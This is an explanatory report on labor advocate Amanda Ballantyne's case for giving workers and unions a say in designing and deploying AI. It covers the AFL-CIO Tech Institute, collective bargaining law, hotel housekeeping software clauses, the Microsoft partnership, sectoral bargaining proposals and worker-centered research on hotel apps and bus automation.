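# Amanda Ballantyne on giving workers and unions a say in how AI is designed and used

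## The Tech Institute and the first statement of the argument, 2021–2022

Amanda Ballantyne is an American labor advocate. From 2021 to 2025 she directed the Technology Institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of labor unions in the United States. She is now a senior fellow at New America, a think tank in Washington. She argues that workers should have a say both when a company designs a workplace technology and when an employer puts it to use. She also argues that collective bargaining, in which a union and an employer negotiate a binding contract, can govern artificial intelligence, and that workers know things about their jobs that make AI systems better.

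These claims need different kinds of support. The claim that workers should have a say is mostly about fairness. Whether bargaining can govern AI depends on what contracts can do, which one can check by reading them. The claim about workers' knowledge is a prediction about how well systems perform, and a manager could accept it while rejecting the rest. For example, a manager might interview every nurse on the ward before buying new software and still see no reason to give the nurses' union any power over the purchase.

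Little of this argument is Ballantyne's alone. Most of the texts have co-authors or were published under an institution's name, and the federation's leaders were making parts of it before she arrived.

### How a union contract reaches a technology

The AFL-CIO lobbies and does research on behalf of its member unions, which negotiate contracts themselves. Early in Ballantyne's time there, it had 57 member unions and 12.5 million workers, according to NNCTA's profile *Amanda Ballantyne*. The AFL-CIO more recently counted 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers.

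Employees choose a union, usually by a vote, and the union then negotiates a contract with their employer over pay, hours and working conditions. American law requires the employer to negotiate in good faith, but not to agree. If the two sides reach a contract, it binds both of them for a fixed term. A worker who thinks the employer has broken it can file a grievance, which under most contracts can go to an outside arbitrator.

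This procedure reaches deployment more directly than design. Suppose a software company builds a program that assigns nurses to patients. This is an example of what researchers call algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, schedule, monitor or evaluate work. While designing the program, the company decides what data it collects, what it tries to minimize (idle time, say, or walking distance) and whether a nurse can overrule it. When the hospital later deploys the program, it decides which wards use it and whether a nurse who ignores it faces discipline. A contract with the hospital can cover the hospital's decisions, but the software company is not a party to that contract. If the company left out any way to overrule the program, the union can press the hospital to demand one or to buy something else, but by then it is bargaining over a finished product, which is why the demand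 for a say extends to design.

### From a commission to an institute

The AFL-CIO took up the subject four years before it hired Ballantyne. Liz Shuler, now its president, wrote in a letter in *Workers and Technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) that the federation brought its member unions together in 2017 to study how technology was affecting workers and how unions could respond. The lesson she drew was that workers are "among the most important stakeholders" in research and development, because they end up using most new technologies. Shuler wrote that they know whether a new tool makes a job safer or more dangerous, and more or less efficient. She does not give the cases behind this lesson.

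Richard Trumka, then the AFL-CIO's president, framed the subject in political terms in a speech at MIT on November 20, 2019. He said the debate about the future of work was fundamentally "about voice," according to MIT Sloan's *AFL-CIO President Richard Trumka Calls For Greater Worker Say In Technology Decisions*. Worker voice means workers' ability to influence decisions at work, and it ranges in strength from consultation to a right to negotiate. Trumka asked who has a say in developing and deploying technology and who decides how to distribute its benefits. Ballantyne's first essay on the subject would take up both questions.

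The Commission on the Future of Work and Unions grew out of this work and led to the Tech Institute. The AFL-CIO announced the institute's launch, with Ballantyne as director, on January 11, 2021, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups and is hostile to left-leaning ones. Ballantyne came from the Main Street Alliance, a network of small business owners. She had run it and related projects for seven years, according to the Albert Shanker Institute's *Amanda Ballantyne*. Earlier, she had been an organizer and policy analyst for two unions, the Communications Workers of America and the Service Employees International Union. She has a law degree from the University of Washington.

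From the start, the institute was meant both to do study and advocacy and to make unions stronger. *AFL-CIO Launches Tech Unit To Navigate Changing Workplace* (Campbell, 2021) described an effort to give workers more say in how automation and AI affect their jobs. Shuler, then the federation's secretary-treasurer, wanted the institute to help labor "grow and deploy our bargaining power." Within a month, more than 5,800 Amazon warehouse workers in Alabama were due to start voting on whether to unionize, and Mashable's *As Amazon Union Vote Starts, AFL-CIO's Tech Think Tank Considers Future* reported that the institute was partly meant to help workers at technology giants organize.

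The institute exists partly to expand collective bargaining, so it has an obvious interest in finding that collective bargaining is a good way to govern technology. That finding may still be right, but it needs evidence from people without that interest.

### The essay of 2022

The first long statement of the argument was *Crafting an Innovation Ecosystem That Works for Working People* (Ballantyne, Woodall and colleagues, 2022), published in the spring and summer 2022 issue of the New England Journal of Public Policy. It made a case about technology in general. Its views are shared, since Ballantyne wrote it with Patrick Woodall, Katie Corrigan and Edward Wytkind, who was later the Tech Institute's interim executive director. The American Federation of Teachers, a member union of the AFL-CIO, had solicited the issue's essays for a conference on July 13, 2022, according to the journal's founding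 editor (O'Malley, *NEJPP Editor's Introduction to the Future of Work Series*).

The four grant that new technology can make work safer, take over tasks that are repetitive or hard on the body, and create new kinds of jobs. It can also displace workers, reduce the skill a job requires, and leave people with less autonomy and less secure incomes. To explain what decides between these outcomes, they start from the point that technologies "do not fall from the sky." People fund them and choose what to build, and different people might have chosen differently. The rest of the argument depends on this step, because workers can claim a say in these decisions only if someone is making them.

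They add that the public pays for much of the research. This is a factual premise, and the amounts are large. In a 2024 essay, Ballantyne and two other co-authors put taxpayer-funded research and development at an estimated $200 billion in 2022 (Issues in Science and Technology's *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*). But that total doesn't show how much public money contributed to any particular product. Public money may have paid for the basic science behind a warehouse robot while a private company paid for the robot itself, and plenty of scheduling software probably benefited no more from public grants than most other software did. The premise is strongest for technologies that can be traced to a public grant and weaker for products further removed from the research.

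Public funding alone also doesn't justify giving unions a seat. If taxpayers have a claim on publicly funded research, so do retirees and shop owners, and Congress already represents all of them when it sets research budgets. Ballantyne and colleagues also need to show that workers bear consequences other taxpayers do not, and that unions are the right bodies to speak for workers. The first claim is easy to defend, since workers can lose their jobs to a new system. The second is harder, because most American workers do not belong to a union. The best defense is probably that unions are the only large organizations whose members choose them to represent people at work.

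Ballantyne and her three colleagues also write that an "oligopoly of Big Tech companies and universities" develops new technologies and imposes them on workers "without their consent or input." Whether workers had input could be checked at each workplace, and the answer would vary, partly because some unions already bargain over technology. Employers have always bought equipment without asking permission, though, and few people think a restaurant wrongs its cooks by replacing the oven. The complaint about consent therefore holds only if new technology changes the job itself, for instance by watching people more closely or taking away decisions they used to make. The harms that the four list (lost autonomy, lost skill, lost security) are of this sort, which suggests that the complaint fits some technologies much better than others.

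The last premise is that new technology brings technology companies enormous profits while working families get no equitable share, and economic and racial inequality rises. The Albert Shanker Institute, a co-host of the conference, put it more bluntly in its summary, *Creating an Innovation Ecosystem that Works for Working People*, writing that the changes have "minted a host of tech billionaires." The premise includes two factual claims, that the gains are unequal and that technology causes a good part of the inequality. The second is much harder to prove, because taxes, trade and the decline of unions were moving at the same time. Whether a share is fair is a moral judgment, which no figure on profits or wages can settle. A reader who thinks that inventors and investors deserve what the market pays them could accept every number and still reject the conclusion.

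### Three seats at the table

Ballantyne and colleagues conclude from these premises that workers and unions "warrant an equal seat at the table" in setting public research policy, developing workplace technology, and collective bargaining. This order roughly follows the life of a technology, from grant-funded early research to use in the workplace.

The federation was already campaigning on research policy. In a letter to members of Congress on June 28, 2021, the AFL-CIO (2021) backed a bill on the National Science Foundation, which funds much of the country's university research. The federation wanted labor organizations to take part in the foundation's "programmatic work," meaning the running of its research programs. Ballantyne used the same phrase when she commented on the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that put public money into semiconductors and science. She said in IAM District 70's *Service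 + Solidarity Spotlight* that the law directs the foundation to bring labor organizations into that work "as stakeholders" and gives applicants for federal grants an incentive to collaborate with unions. She expected "a different paradigm" in federal research.

The federation quickly got something close to what it had asked for, but it is less clear that it got an equal seat. A stakeholder can attend, comment and object, but cannot stop a grant. An incentive works only on applicants who think a union partner will help them win. It has no effect on those who don't seek federal money, such as a company that builds software with its own funds.

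The four justify the seat in development differently, by pointing to "more effective workplace technologies," the 2022 version of the claim that workers' knowledge improves systems. The person who does a job knows where the official procedure departs from what happens on a busy shift, and a designer who never asks will build for the official procedure. The 2024 essay's example of harm is hospitals that used remote monitoring equipment to replace skilled nurses with less-skilled workers. This shows a technology lowering the skill in a job, but not that equipment designed with nurses would have monitored patients better. Showing that would require comparing systems built with and without the people who use them.

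Workers also have a reason to withhold what they know, since a clerk who explains every shortcut to a design team may be helping to build the system that replaces them. Ballantyne and colleagues present more effective technology and the protection of workers' interests as parts of one program, but the two can conflict when the most effective technology is the one that needs the fewest people. Bargaining could reconcile them. If a union has won a contract clause on retraining or layoffs, its members can speak openly to designers because the contract limits how the employer can use what they say against them. If so, bargaining has to happen before the design team starts asking questions, and it has to bind the employer who will eventually buy the system.

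Of the three places, bargaining is where "equal" is closest to true, because each side can refuse the other's terms and what they agree on is enforceable. But workers have this power only where they have a union, and their negotiators have to understand the technology well enough to know what to ask for. To help negotiators do this, the Tech Institute and Thomas Kochan, who studies employment relations at MIT, planned an online class that same year to train labor representatives to negotiate about technology. It was due to start in September 2022 (MIT Sloan).

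### Where AI stood in 2022

AI is a small part of this early material. The essay's abstract refers to "automation and new technologies" but doesn't mention AI. The Shanker Institute's summary includes AI in a list with advanced robotics, big data and social media. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, more than four months after the conference, so the chatbots and writing tools that most people now think of as AI were not yet common at work.

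The date explains only part of this, though. The Tech Institute had named AI as one of its concerns at its launch, and other contributors wrote about AI directly in the same issue, the New England Journal of Public Policy's *The Future of Work* (2022). Gabriela Ramos wrote about its effects on jobs and skills, and Rob Weil contributed "Jasmine's Day: An AI Education Story." Ballantyne and her colleagues seem to have wanted an argument about technology of any kind. Their points about public funding, missing consent and unequal gains would apply about as well to a warehouse robot as to a language model.

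An argument that applies to every technology is limited because it cannot draw on anything specific to AI, such as a vendor's ability to change a model's behavior with an update halfway through a three-year contract. In 2022 the case for bargaining was that it protects workers when technology changes their jobs, which unions had long said about machinery. Ballantyne made a larger claim to the US Senate in 2023, that bargaining could also be a way to govern AI.

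## Collective bargaining as a way to govern AI, 2023–2024

In October 2023, Ballantyne took her argument that collective bargaining can govern AI in the workplace to the Senate. She made it in written comments for the second AI Insight Forum, one of a series of closed meetings at which senators heard from outside experts. A contract can set binding rules on what a program may decide about an employee, what data it may collect and what happens when it makes a mistake, but it can do little about dangers that AI poses to people outside the workplace.

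The forum was about innovation. Of the 18 outside participants who gave statements, only Ballantyne came from a labor organization, according to the Office of Senator Chuck Schumer's *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The others included the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and John Doerr. Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress* cites an Axios count of 12 industry executives, five academics, three members of civil society and one labor leader. On the morning of the forum, 24 organizations sent Schumer a letter asking the Senate to put workers' rights, including the right to bargain, at the center of its debates on AI.

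Labor had more speakers at a separate forum on the workforce on November 1. So senators heard from several unions about what AI does to jobs, but from only one labor representative about how companies develop it, although Ballantyne and three co-authors had asked the year before for a role in development. The workforce forum also included critics, such as the speaker from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who argued that job losses from AI would be manageable and that automation was critical to raising wages, as ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023) recounts. If that is right, a union that slows automation could cost workers money. But higher output per worker doesn't determine how much of the gain goes into wages, which unions bargain over.

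In April 2022 the Commerce Department named Ballantyne to the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president on AI policy, including its effects on the workforce. None of the other 26 members listed in NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce Appoints 27 Members to National AI Advisory Committee* came from a labor organization, while Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, IBM and NVIDIA each had someone on the committee. She was still a member when it issued its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024). Employers did not have to follow the committee's recommendations.

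At a Senate briefing on automated management, Ballantyne appeared with Jeanna Schow, a local officer of the Communications Workers of America (CWA) with 23 years of call center experience. According to CWA, Schow said that monitoring software had made the job more stressful and was biased against workers whose pronunciation or style of speech it failed to recognize. This is one worker's account, but a contract could address the problem she described.

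### What the federation asked of Congress

The AFL-CIO set out its requests in a statement for a Senate hearing on September 25, 2024. The hearing record, the Senate HELP Committee's *Reading the Room* (2025), credits the Tech Institute, but the statement represents the whole federation and names no author. The four witnesses were a human resources director, LinkedIn's chief economist and representatives of two groups that promote AI education, and no union testified.

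The hearing was about preparing workers for AI, and the federation objected to that framing. It said workers had always learned to use new technology, so training was only part of the answer. It wanted workers involved in the design, development and deployment of AI, and in the policies that govern all three. It asked Congress to remove legal obstacles to forming unions, support union-led training, and require that harm to workers be considered and reduced before a system is used. It also wanted the Department of Labor to enforce AI rules.

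The federation called organizing and bargaining "central" and said that more worker power would ensure that policies deal with questions such as who is liable when a technology causes harm and whether workers can opt out of data collection. A contract can settle the opt-out question for the workers it covers, but only part of the liability question. For example, a hospital and a nurses' union can agree that the hospital will not discipline a nurse for following a faulty program, but they cannot decide whether an injured patient may sue the software's maker.

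The federation also gave the example of artists and performers, whose copyrighted work AI companies had used for training without consent or payment. Some of these workers had gone on strike and won protections in their contracts, but the federation said they still needed Congress to act. A screenwriter's contract binds the studio, but the company that trained a model on the screenplay may never have dealt with the union.

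In a letter for the same hearing, the National Retail Federation, which represents employers, wrote that current laws were sufficient to protect employees. It said automated systems make stores and warehouses safer, help pay workers accurately and give "objective assessments" of performance. Federal law covers discrimination, unpaid wages and unsafe conditions, but no general federal statute lets a cashier see how a productivity score works or challenge it. A union can try to win rights like these in a contract.

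### From advance notice to arbitration

Under a typical technology clause, the employer first has to tell the union that a new system is coming. If the union hears about it only after the purchase, the employer has already spent the money and has much less reason to change its plans.

The two sides then negotiate, either over whether to adopt the system at all or only over its effects, such as layoffs, retraining, workload and discipline. In December 2023, workers at ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, reached a tentative agreement on AI. The company would notify the union when AI might affect its members' work, and would bargain over the impacts if the union asked, according to CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*. ZeniMax also committed to uses of AI that augment human abilities and do not harm workers, but the union did not gain a veto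 over AI tools.

A contract can also directly limit how an employer uses AI, for example by barring it from disciplining workers based on an automated score alone. Such limits depend on careful wording. Jerome Morrison, an officer of a CWA local, pointed out in a CWA webinar that "AI" is too broad a term, since it could mean machine learning, management software or surveillance. If a clause names only "artificial intelligence," the employer can argue that its scheduling program is ordinary software.

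The last step is enforcement. Suppose a call center suspends a worker because its software misheard her accent and scored her calls badly. If her grievance goes to arbitration, the arbitrator can usually order the employer to lift the suspension and restore her pay. But to win, the union needs to find out how the software produced the score, so access to data can matter as much as the negotiated limit on AI.

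Collective bargaining has advantages over a statute. The rules can fit one workplace, the people who negotiate them know the job, and a worker can enforce them without going to court. But contracts often run for several years and usually forbid strikes during that time. If an employer introduces a new AI system mid-contract and the contract only requires it to discuss the system's effects, the union may have little leverage.

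### What the law obliges employers to bargain over

The National Labor Relations Act, which covers most private employers, requires bargaining over wages, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment." An employer generally cannot change any of these until it has bargained with the union to agreement or a genuine deadlock. After a deadlock, it can usually impose its final offer.

The duty to bargain does not clearly cover decisions about technology. In *Fibreboard* (1964), the Supreme Court held that a company had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's workers. Justice Potter Stewart agreed, but wrote separately that some decisions, such as investing in labor-saving machinery, "lie at the core of entrepreneurial control" and fall outside the duty. The Court moved toward this view in *First National Maintenance* (1981), ruling that a company could end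 part of its business for economic reasons without bargaining over the decision, though it still had to bargain over the effects on its employees. The Court also listed product design among the decisions that affect employment only indirectly.

The duty to bargain therefore covers some uses of workplace AI and not others. Software that watches employees or generates grounds for discipline looks like a working condition, and the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, held in 1997 that an employer had to bargain over hidden cameras. An employer that buys a system to do the work of 50 clerks has a better argument that the decision belongs to management alone, although it would have to bargain over what happens to the clerks. The duty is even less likely to cover a software company's choices about its own product. Many unions have also signed contracts with a "management rights"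 clause, which may give up the right to bargain over new equipment.

Labor's own proposals reflect these gaps. *A worker-centered approach to policy in the era of AI*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labor movement, suggests that Congress clarify workers' right to bargain about AI. CWA wants the law to require bargaining over design and implementation before an employer adopts a technology, which suggests that existing law does not.

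### The hotel workers' clauses

UNITE HERE, which represents hotel, casino and food service workers, offers the most detailed example of a union bargaining over these systems. Carlos Aramayo, president of its Boston-based local, told the Senate in October 2025 that since 2018 the union had won technology clauses in contracts covering over two-thirds of its members (Aramayo, 2025, *Written Statement of UNITE HERE*). The clauses require employers to negotiate over the introduction of new technology and the changes it causes. He said the union had used them to reach about a hundred agreements at hundreds of worksites. In several cases, the union had to strike or threaten to strike to win the clause.

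Some of those agreements deal with software that assigns rooms to housekeepers. Before hotels used it, housekeepers got a list of rooms in the morning and chose the order themselves, often alternating between rooms guests had left, which need a full cleaning, and easier rooms where guests were staying on. The union asked more than a hundred housekeepers to record the assignments the software gave them. In one case, a housekeeper with 11 rooms on two floors had to switch floors four times and wings three times, pushing a cart that can weigh several hundred pounds. In other cases, the software put the hardest rooms at the start of the shift.

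UNITE HERE responded by negotiating agreements that let the program recommend an order for cleaning rooms but not dictate it. A housekeeper can clean the rooms in whatever order suits her, and the union can file a grievance if a manager disciplines her for it. The change doesn't require new software, because the order depends partly on how managers set up the program. Aramayo called the bad assignments "management decisions (or indecisions)" about configuration. Much of the harm here came from choices the hotel could change, which is an important reply to the objection that a contract does not bind the developer.

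The evidence is weaker on results. The housekeepers' records show that bad assignments happened but not how common they were, and the union chose which ones to describe. Aramayo said the agreements would "hopefully" help housekeepers avoid injury but gave no before-and-after injury rates. Being free to reorder rooms also helps less if the hotel still expects a housekeeper to finish as many rooms as the program assumes she can. Academic researchers have since studied this kind of software with housekeepers, as the next section describes.

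UNITE HERE treats bargaining as only part of the solution. It asked Congress to regulate AI in hiring directly, because the discrimination it fears goes beyond any single worksite. It also asked for policies that involve workers in design, noting that outside vendors write most hotel software and consider the worker's experience only as far as it helps sell the product.

### The agreement with Microsoft

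In December 2023, the AFL-CIO announced a partnership with Microsoft, an AI developer. The two promised to teach labor leaders and workers about AI, bring workers' views into its development, and support policies on workers' skills, according to Microsoft (2023). Workers and union leaders would give feedback directly to the people building Microsoft's products, starting with summits at the company. Workshops for particular occupations would run from 2024 through 2026.

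The agreement also included a neutrality framework for AFL-CIO unions. Where employees showed interest in joining one of these unions, Microsoft would stay neutral, meaning it would not oppose their efforts to organize, according to the HR Policy Association's *Microsoft-AFL-CIO AI Partnership Includes Pathbreaking Union Neutrality Pledge*. The association, which represents employers, thought this could conceivably lead to a new approach to labor relations more broadly. Microsoft already had a neutrality agreement with CWA covering video game workers, and it had begun to change its approach to unions while seeking regulators' approval to buy the game company Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion.

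Neutrality makes it easier for Microsoft's employees to win a contract, but the feedback program is not a contract and gives nobody the power to stop or change a product. A nurse whose hospital uses Microsoft's AI can tell its designers what is wrong with it, but she cannot file a grievance against Microsoft if they ignore her.

The early results were modest. Leaders of unions representing teachers, nurses, electrical workers and others met Microsoft executives at a two-day summit in 2024, according to GeekWire's *Unions finally get a foot in the door at Microsoft*. Asked how workers' feedback would influence products, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, cited work with the American Federation of Teachers on automating basic tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint slides. That may save teachers time, but Microsoft would have every reason to build such a feature anyway. A better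 test would be a request from workers that made a product harder to sell to their employers. Shuler said at the summit that no disagreements had come up yet.

Unions were still not established among Microsoft's core engineers or corporate staff in the United States. Even if the engineers had a union, the Supreme Court's view of product design suggests that it could not insist on bargaining over what the company's AI does in a hospital.

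Microsoft has kept working with unions since. In *Putting AI to work with the building trades* (2026), it announced an expanded partnership with North America's Building Trades Unions to support a skilled workforce for building AI's infrastructure. The partnership offers construction workers jobs and training, which is different from giving office workers a say over AI. Bomey (2026) reported in *Why unions are split over AI as data centers take off* that unions are divided partly because data centers bring work to some of their members while AI may replace others.

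### Most workers have no contract

The main objection to governing AI through union contracts is that they cover few American workers. In 2025 only 10.0% of wage and salary workers belonged to a union, half the share in 1983, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members — 2025* (2026). Unions represented 11.2% of workers, a figure the Economic Policy Institute also reports. This is the better measure here because contracts also cover some workers who are not members.

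The gap is wider in the private sector, where 5.9% of workers are union members, against 32.9% in the public sector, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Data Show Union Membership Stable Despite Challenges* (2026). Membership is 1.5% in financial activities and 2.1% in professional and business services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union membership rate 10.0 percent in 2025* (2026). These industries employ many of the college-educated office workers whom a Pew study, cited by GeekWire, found more likely to feel AI's effects. Collective bargaining is therefore scarcest in some of the industries where AI may change jobs the most. UNITE HERE's clauses reach most of its own members, but only 3.0% of leisure and hospitality workers belong to any union.

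Union contracts can help workers they do not cover. Nonunion employers sometimes match union wages, and a vendor that adds an override button for unionized hotels can sell the same version to every hotel. But a nonunion hotel can switch the button off, and its housekeepers have no contract that forbids this.

The more direct response is to make union contracts more common. On November 30, 2026, the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, part of a series produced with the Tech Institute, urged policymakers to pass bills like the Protecting the Right to Organize (PRO) Act. That bill would keep employers out of the union election process and provide a way to reach a first contract. *There's Never Been a Better Time to Pass the PRO Act*, published in the magazine *In These Times*, called on the incoming Democratic Congress to make the bill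 a priority. But Republicans have repeatedly blocked such legislation, and President Trump could veto it.

### Bargaining for a whole industry

Other proposals call for sectoral bargaining, in which unions negotiate with many employers at once and the terms apply across an industry. In the Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* (October 2026), Glass argued that having many union members in an industry is sometimes not enough to protect workers through a technological change, and that sectoral bargaining can help.

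Sectoral bargaining would also partly answer the objection about developers. One hotel has little influence over a software company, which can afford to lose the sale. If every hotel in a state had to let housekeepers overrule the program, a vendor that wanted to sell there would have to allow it, even though it was not a party to the agreement.

American law makes this hard. Employers may agree to bargain as a group, and many in construction and entertainment do, but the law does not require them to. States cannot simply require it of most private employers either, because the National Labor Relations Act preempts, or overrides, state laws on the same subject. In November 2026, Patrick Oakford proposed in the Roosevelt Institute brief *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* that Congress lift preemption for multi-employer bargaining over AI and related technologies. The brief also considers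 industry standard boards, which are usually public bodies on which labor, business and government recommend minimum standards. Those standards can cover workers who have no union.

Lynn Rhinehart, a former general counsel of the AFL-CIO, supports broader bargaining but argued two months earlier, in *Building Toward Sectoral Bargaining* (2026), that changing preemption is dangerous. Preemption also stops states hostile to unions from weakening them, she wrote, and Republicans fully control more state governments than Democrats do. She suggested that Congress instead require bargaining with several employers when workers ask for it, unless an employer can show that it is impossible. Oakford's narrower change would probably expose unions to less of this risk than a general repeal, though how much less would depend on the wording.

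States can already act for workers whom federal labor law leaves out. Block and Sachs (2026) report in *Why States Are the Key to the Modern Labor Movement* that 70,000 rideshare drivers in Massachusetts won a union in spring 2026. Federal law does not currently treat these drivers as employees, so the state was free to set up industry-wide bargaining for them. The Harvard center that Block and Sachs lead has drafted a model law for other states. States could pass it as a "trigger law," which would take broader effect wherever the federal act stops applying, but federal courts have provisionally blocked most of what California and New York tried to do with their own trigger laws (Center for Labor and a Just Economy, 2026).

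The drivers' union will test whether sectoral bargaining works in the United States and whether people join a union when they can get its benefits without joining. It will not help workers such as bank clerks or hotel housekeepers, because federal law already covers their bargaining and prevents states from regulating it. Industry-wide bargaining over AI in their jobs still depends on Congress or on employers agreeing to it voluntarily.

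## Bringing unions into AI research, 2024

Unions usually bargain over an AI system after someone else has built it. In fall 2024, Ballantyne proposed involving them earlier, through government-funded research. She made the case in *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. She wrote it with Jodi Forlizzi, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who studies how people use technology, and Crystal Weise, a colleague at the Tech Institute.

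The three argue that workers are experts in what they do and what they need. They say public research mostly leaves workers out, and so helps produce technology that can harm them and that they have little reason to trust. They want publicly funded work on AI to adopt worker-centered research and development, which "consults workers about their needs and experiences through their unions." This is a more modest demand than the "equal seat" of the 2022 essay.

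They support the argument with research on hotel housekeepers, bus drivers, industrial robots and how much say workers want. Forlizzi had worked on the hotel and bus projects.

### The housekeepers' app

The hotel research is the most detailed. Carnegie Mellon and several other universities did it with UNITE HERE, the hotel workers' union. The National Science Foundation paid for it. Paul Schwalb of UNITE HERE told the Senate that, as far as the union knew, no union had shared one of the foundation's grants before.

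For *Designing for Wellbeing* (2023), Spektor, Fox and colleagues worked with 75 unionized housekeepers between 2020 and 2022. Most of them attended one of three 90-minute workshops about a room assignment app, which the researchers call UpKeep to keep the vendor anonymous. The housekeepers' complaints about floor changes and heavy carts matched the union's records, and they added that the app did not account for how dirty a room was. Five who knew the app especially well then each joined two one-hour sessions, and the researchers turned their ideas into mock screens. One screen grayed out the "assign room" button when a supervisor tried to give someone more rooms than the union contract allowed. Another let a housekeeper turn down a room, but the participants dropped the idea because they thought anyone who used the button could lose her job.

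An example with invented numbers shows what an app like this can miss. Suppose a housekeeper has six rooms to clean, with A, C and E on the third floor and B, D and F on the seventh. Guests have checked out of A, B and C, which take 40 minutes each. The guests in D, E and F are staying on, and those rooms take 20 minutes each. Moving the cart takes six minutes between floors and one minute between rooms on the same floor. A VIP is waiting for room A, another guest wants to check in early to room B, and the hotel ranks the other rooms alphabetically.

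| What the program considers | Order of rooms | Time moving the cart | All rooms done after | Room B ready after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest priority alone | A, B, C, D, E, F | 30 minutes | 210 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Priority and distance | A, C, E, B, D, F | 10 minutes | 190 minutes | 148 minutes |
| Priority, distance and effort | A, E, C, D, B, F | 10 minutes | 190 minutes | 169 minutes |

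If the housekeeper follows guest priority alone, she changes floors five times and cleans the three hardest rooms in a row. Considering distance as well saves 20 minutes. Adding effort saves no more time, but it gives her an easier room after each hard one. The drawback is that the guest waiting for room B gets it more than an hour later. She could instead clean the rooms in the order A, B, D, F, C, E, which would take 195 minutes and have B ready on time, but C would be ready 42 minutes later than under the first plan.

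The housekeeper knows what it takes to move the cart, and the program needs that information. But her knowledge doesn't determine how long a guest should wait or who benefits from the 20 minutes saved. The hotel could use that time to have her clean most of another room, so she would walk less but work just as long.

Real apps use similar rankings. HotSOS Housekeeping ranks rooms using checkouts, requests for early check-in and VIP status, according to Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*. But Spektor and colleagues did not build a working version of the housekeepers' ideas or test whether it made cleaning a hotel faster. They also worked remotely because of the pandemic, so they couldn't see how each hotel had set up the app, or tell whether a complaint was about the software or a lack of training. Union leaders and staff recruited the participants, most of whom were already active in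 changing their workplaces.

In May 2023, Spektor, Fox and colleagues spent three days at a unionized West Coast hotel, where they interviewed 60 people, including 37 housekeepers (*Working Together*, 2025). The housekeepers could mostly choose the order of their rooms because of their union contract. The earlier paper had described this choice as an app feature that most hotels left switched off, but in 2025 the researchers wrote that the app didn't directly support it. The hotel got around this by giving every room the same priority, and a housekeeper could press "come back later" until she reached the room she wanted. Supervisors still made housekeepers clean VIP rooms when the app assigned them.

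This supports UNITE HERE's account of what its contracts can do, but it is not evidence about performance, and Spektor and colleagues say they did not measure effects. Some of the same researchers have since planned a national survey of housekeepers. The Russell Sage Foundation, which is funding the survey, describes research on how these systems affect job quality as limited.

### Bus drivers and robotaxis

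According to the essay, bus drivers in the United States and Canada shared what they knew with professors of policy and engineering from 2021 to 2023. The drivers pointed out that they deal with snow, floods, construction and lost GPS signals. They also help passengers in medical emergencies and assist people with disabilities. An engineer trying to automate driving could easily overlook these duties besides driving.

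The Tech Institute, the Transport Workers Union and the Amalgamated Transit Union were partners in the project. By 2024 the researchers were "codesigning" transit technology with the people who operate it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Partner with Mass Transit Operators for Better Technology*. Mass Transit's *Carnegie Mellon University researching impact of autonomous technology on transportation workers’ jobs* (2024) reported that the researchers were looking at tools for detecting pedestrians, staying in lane and responding to emergencies, with support from a US Department of Transportation research center.

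Ballantyne and her co-authors say that a 2022 white paper came out of this work and concluded that automation cannot replace drivers' many roles. In the summary of that paper, *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?*, Martelaro, Fox and colleagues (2022) wrote more cautiously that buses and vans would be "highly likely" to keep needing skilled operators. They based much of their case on crash investigations, the limits of sensors and what happened to pilots when airliners became more automated. They published in spring 2022, so they could not have used what drivers said later that year or in 2023.

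One crash that Martelaro and colleagues describe supports the essay's point about design. In 2017 a truck in Las Vegas slowly backed into a self-driving shuttle that had stopped. The attendant on board, who had driven full-size buses for three years, pressed the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual control and move out of the way. The operating company said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies. A bus driver who tried the shuttle beforehand might well have asked how to back it up quickly. But human operators also make mistakes. Martelaro and colleagues describe another shuttle that hit a blind athlete at the Tokyo Paralympics after its operator overrode the automation, wrongly assuming that the athlete could see the vehicle.

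The paper recommended that transit authorities include frontline workers and their unions when they analyze the hazards of automation. The Transport Workers Union welcomed the paper in *Carnegie Mellon University researchers echo what TWU has long said* (2022), which called the research "independent," although the essay later described the union as a collaborator. The findings agreed with what the union already believed, though its involvement doesn't make them wrong.

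The essay also discusses robotaxis, which had blocked traffic and emergency crews and, in one case, dragged a pedestrian. The three argue that if transport workers had helped evaluate these cars, they could have warned against replacing human judgment with vehicles that cannot respond safely to unpredictable streets.

In a paper drafted in November 2020, the Transport Workers Union (2021) asked lawmakers to require fail-safe systems in automated transit vehicles. A later version, the union's *New Technologies in Transit Systems* (2021), had sections on the risks to passengers, pedestrians and other vehicles. San Francisco's fire department also complained about robotaxis getting in the way of its crews before California let two companies expand their services there in August 2023. No one was obliged to act on these warnings, and consultation does not create such an obligation.

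It is harder to say whether transport workers would have foreseen the worst failure. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by the company Cruise. The robotaxi hit her too, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. A bus driver could have told the engineers not to move a vehicle until they know where the person is. But that advice had to reach the people writing the rules for what the car does after a crash, and a general warning about human judgment would not have been enough.

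The general warning has also held up less well than the specific ones. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, Cruise's main rival, compared 56.7 million miles driven by its cars without a human at the wheel with the record of human drivers in the same areas. They found that the cars had far fewer crashes that injured people, including pedestrians. Waymo has an obvious interest in that result, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that no robotaxi can drive safely. It doesn't settle the question for buses, because even a bus that drives itself perfectly can't help a passenger who has collapsed.

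### Robots and the voice gap

The essay cites a study of industrial robots across 14 industries and 16 years. According to the essay, workers with some control over the robots felt more capable and closer to their coworkers than those with less.

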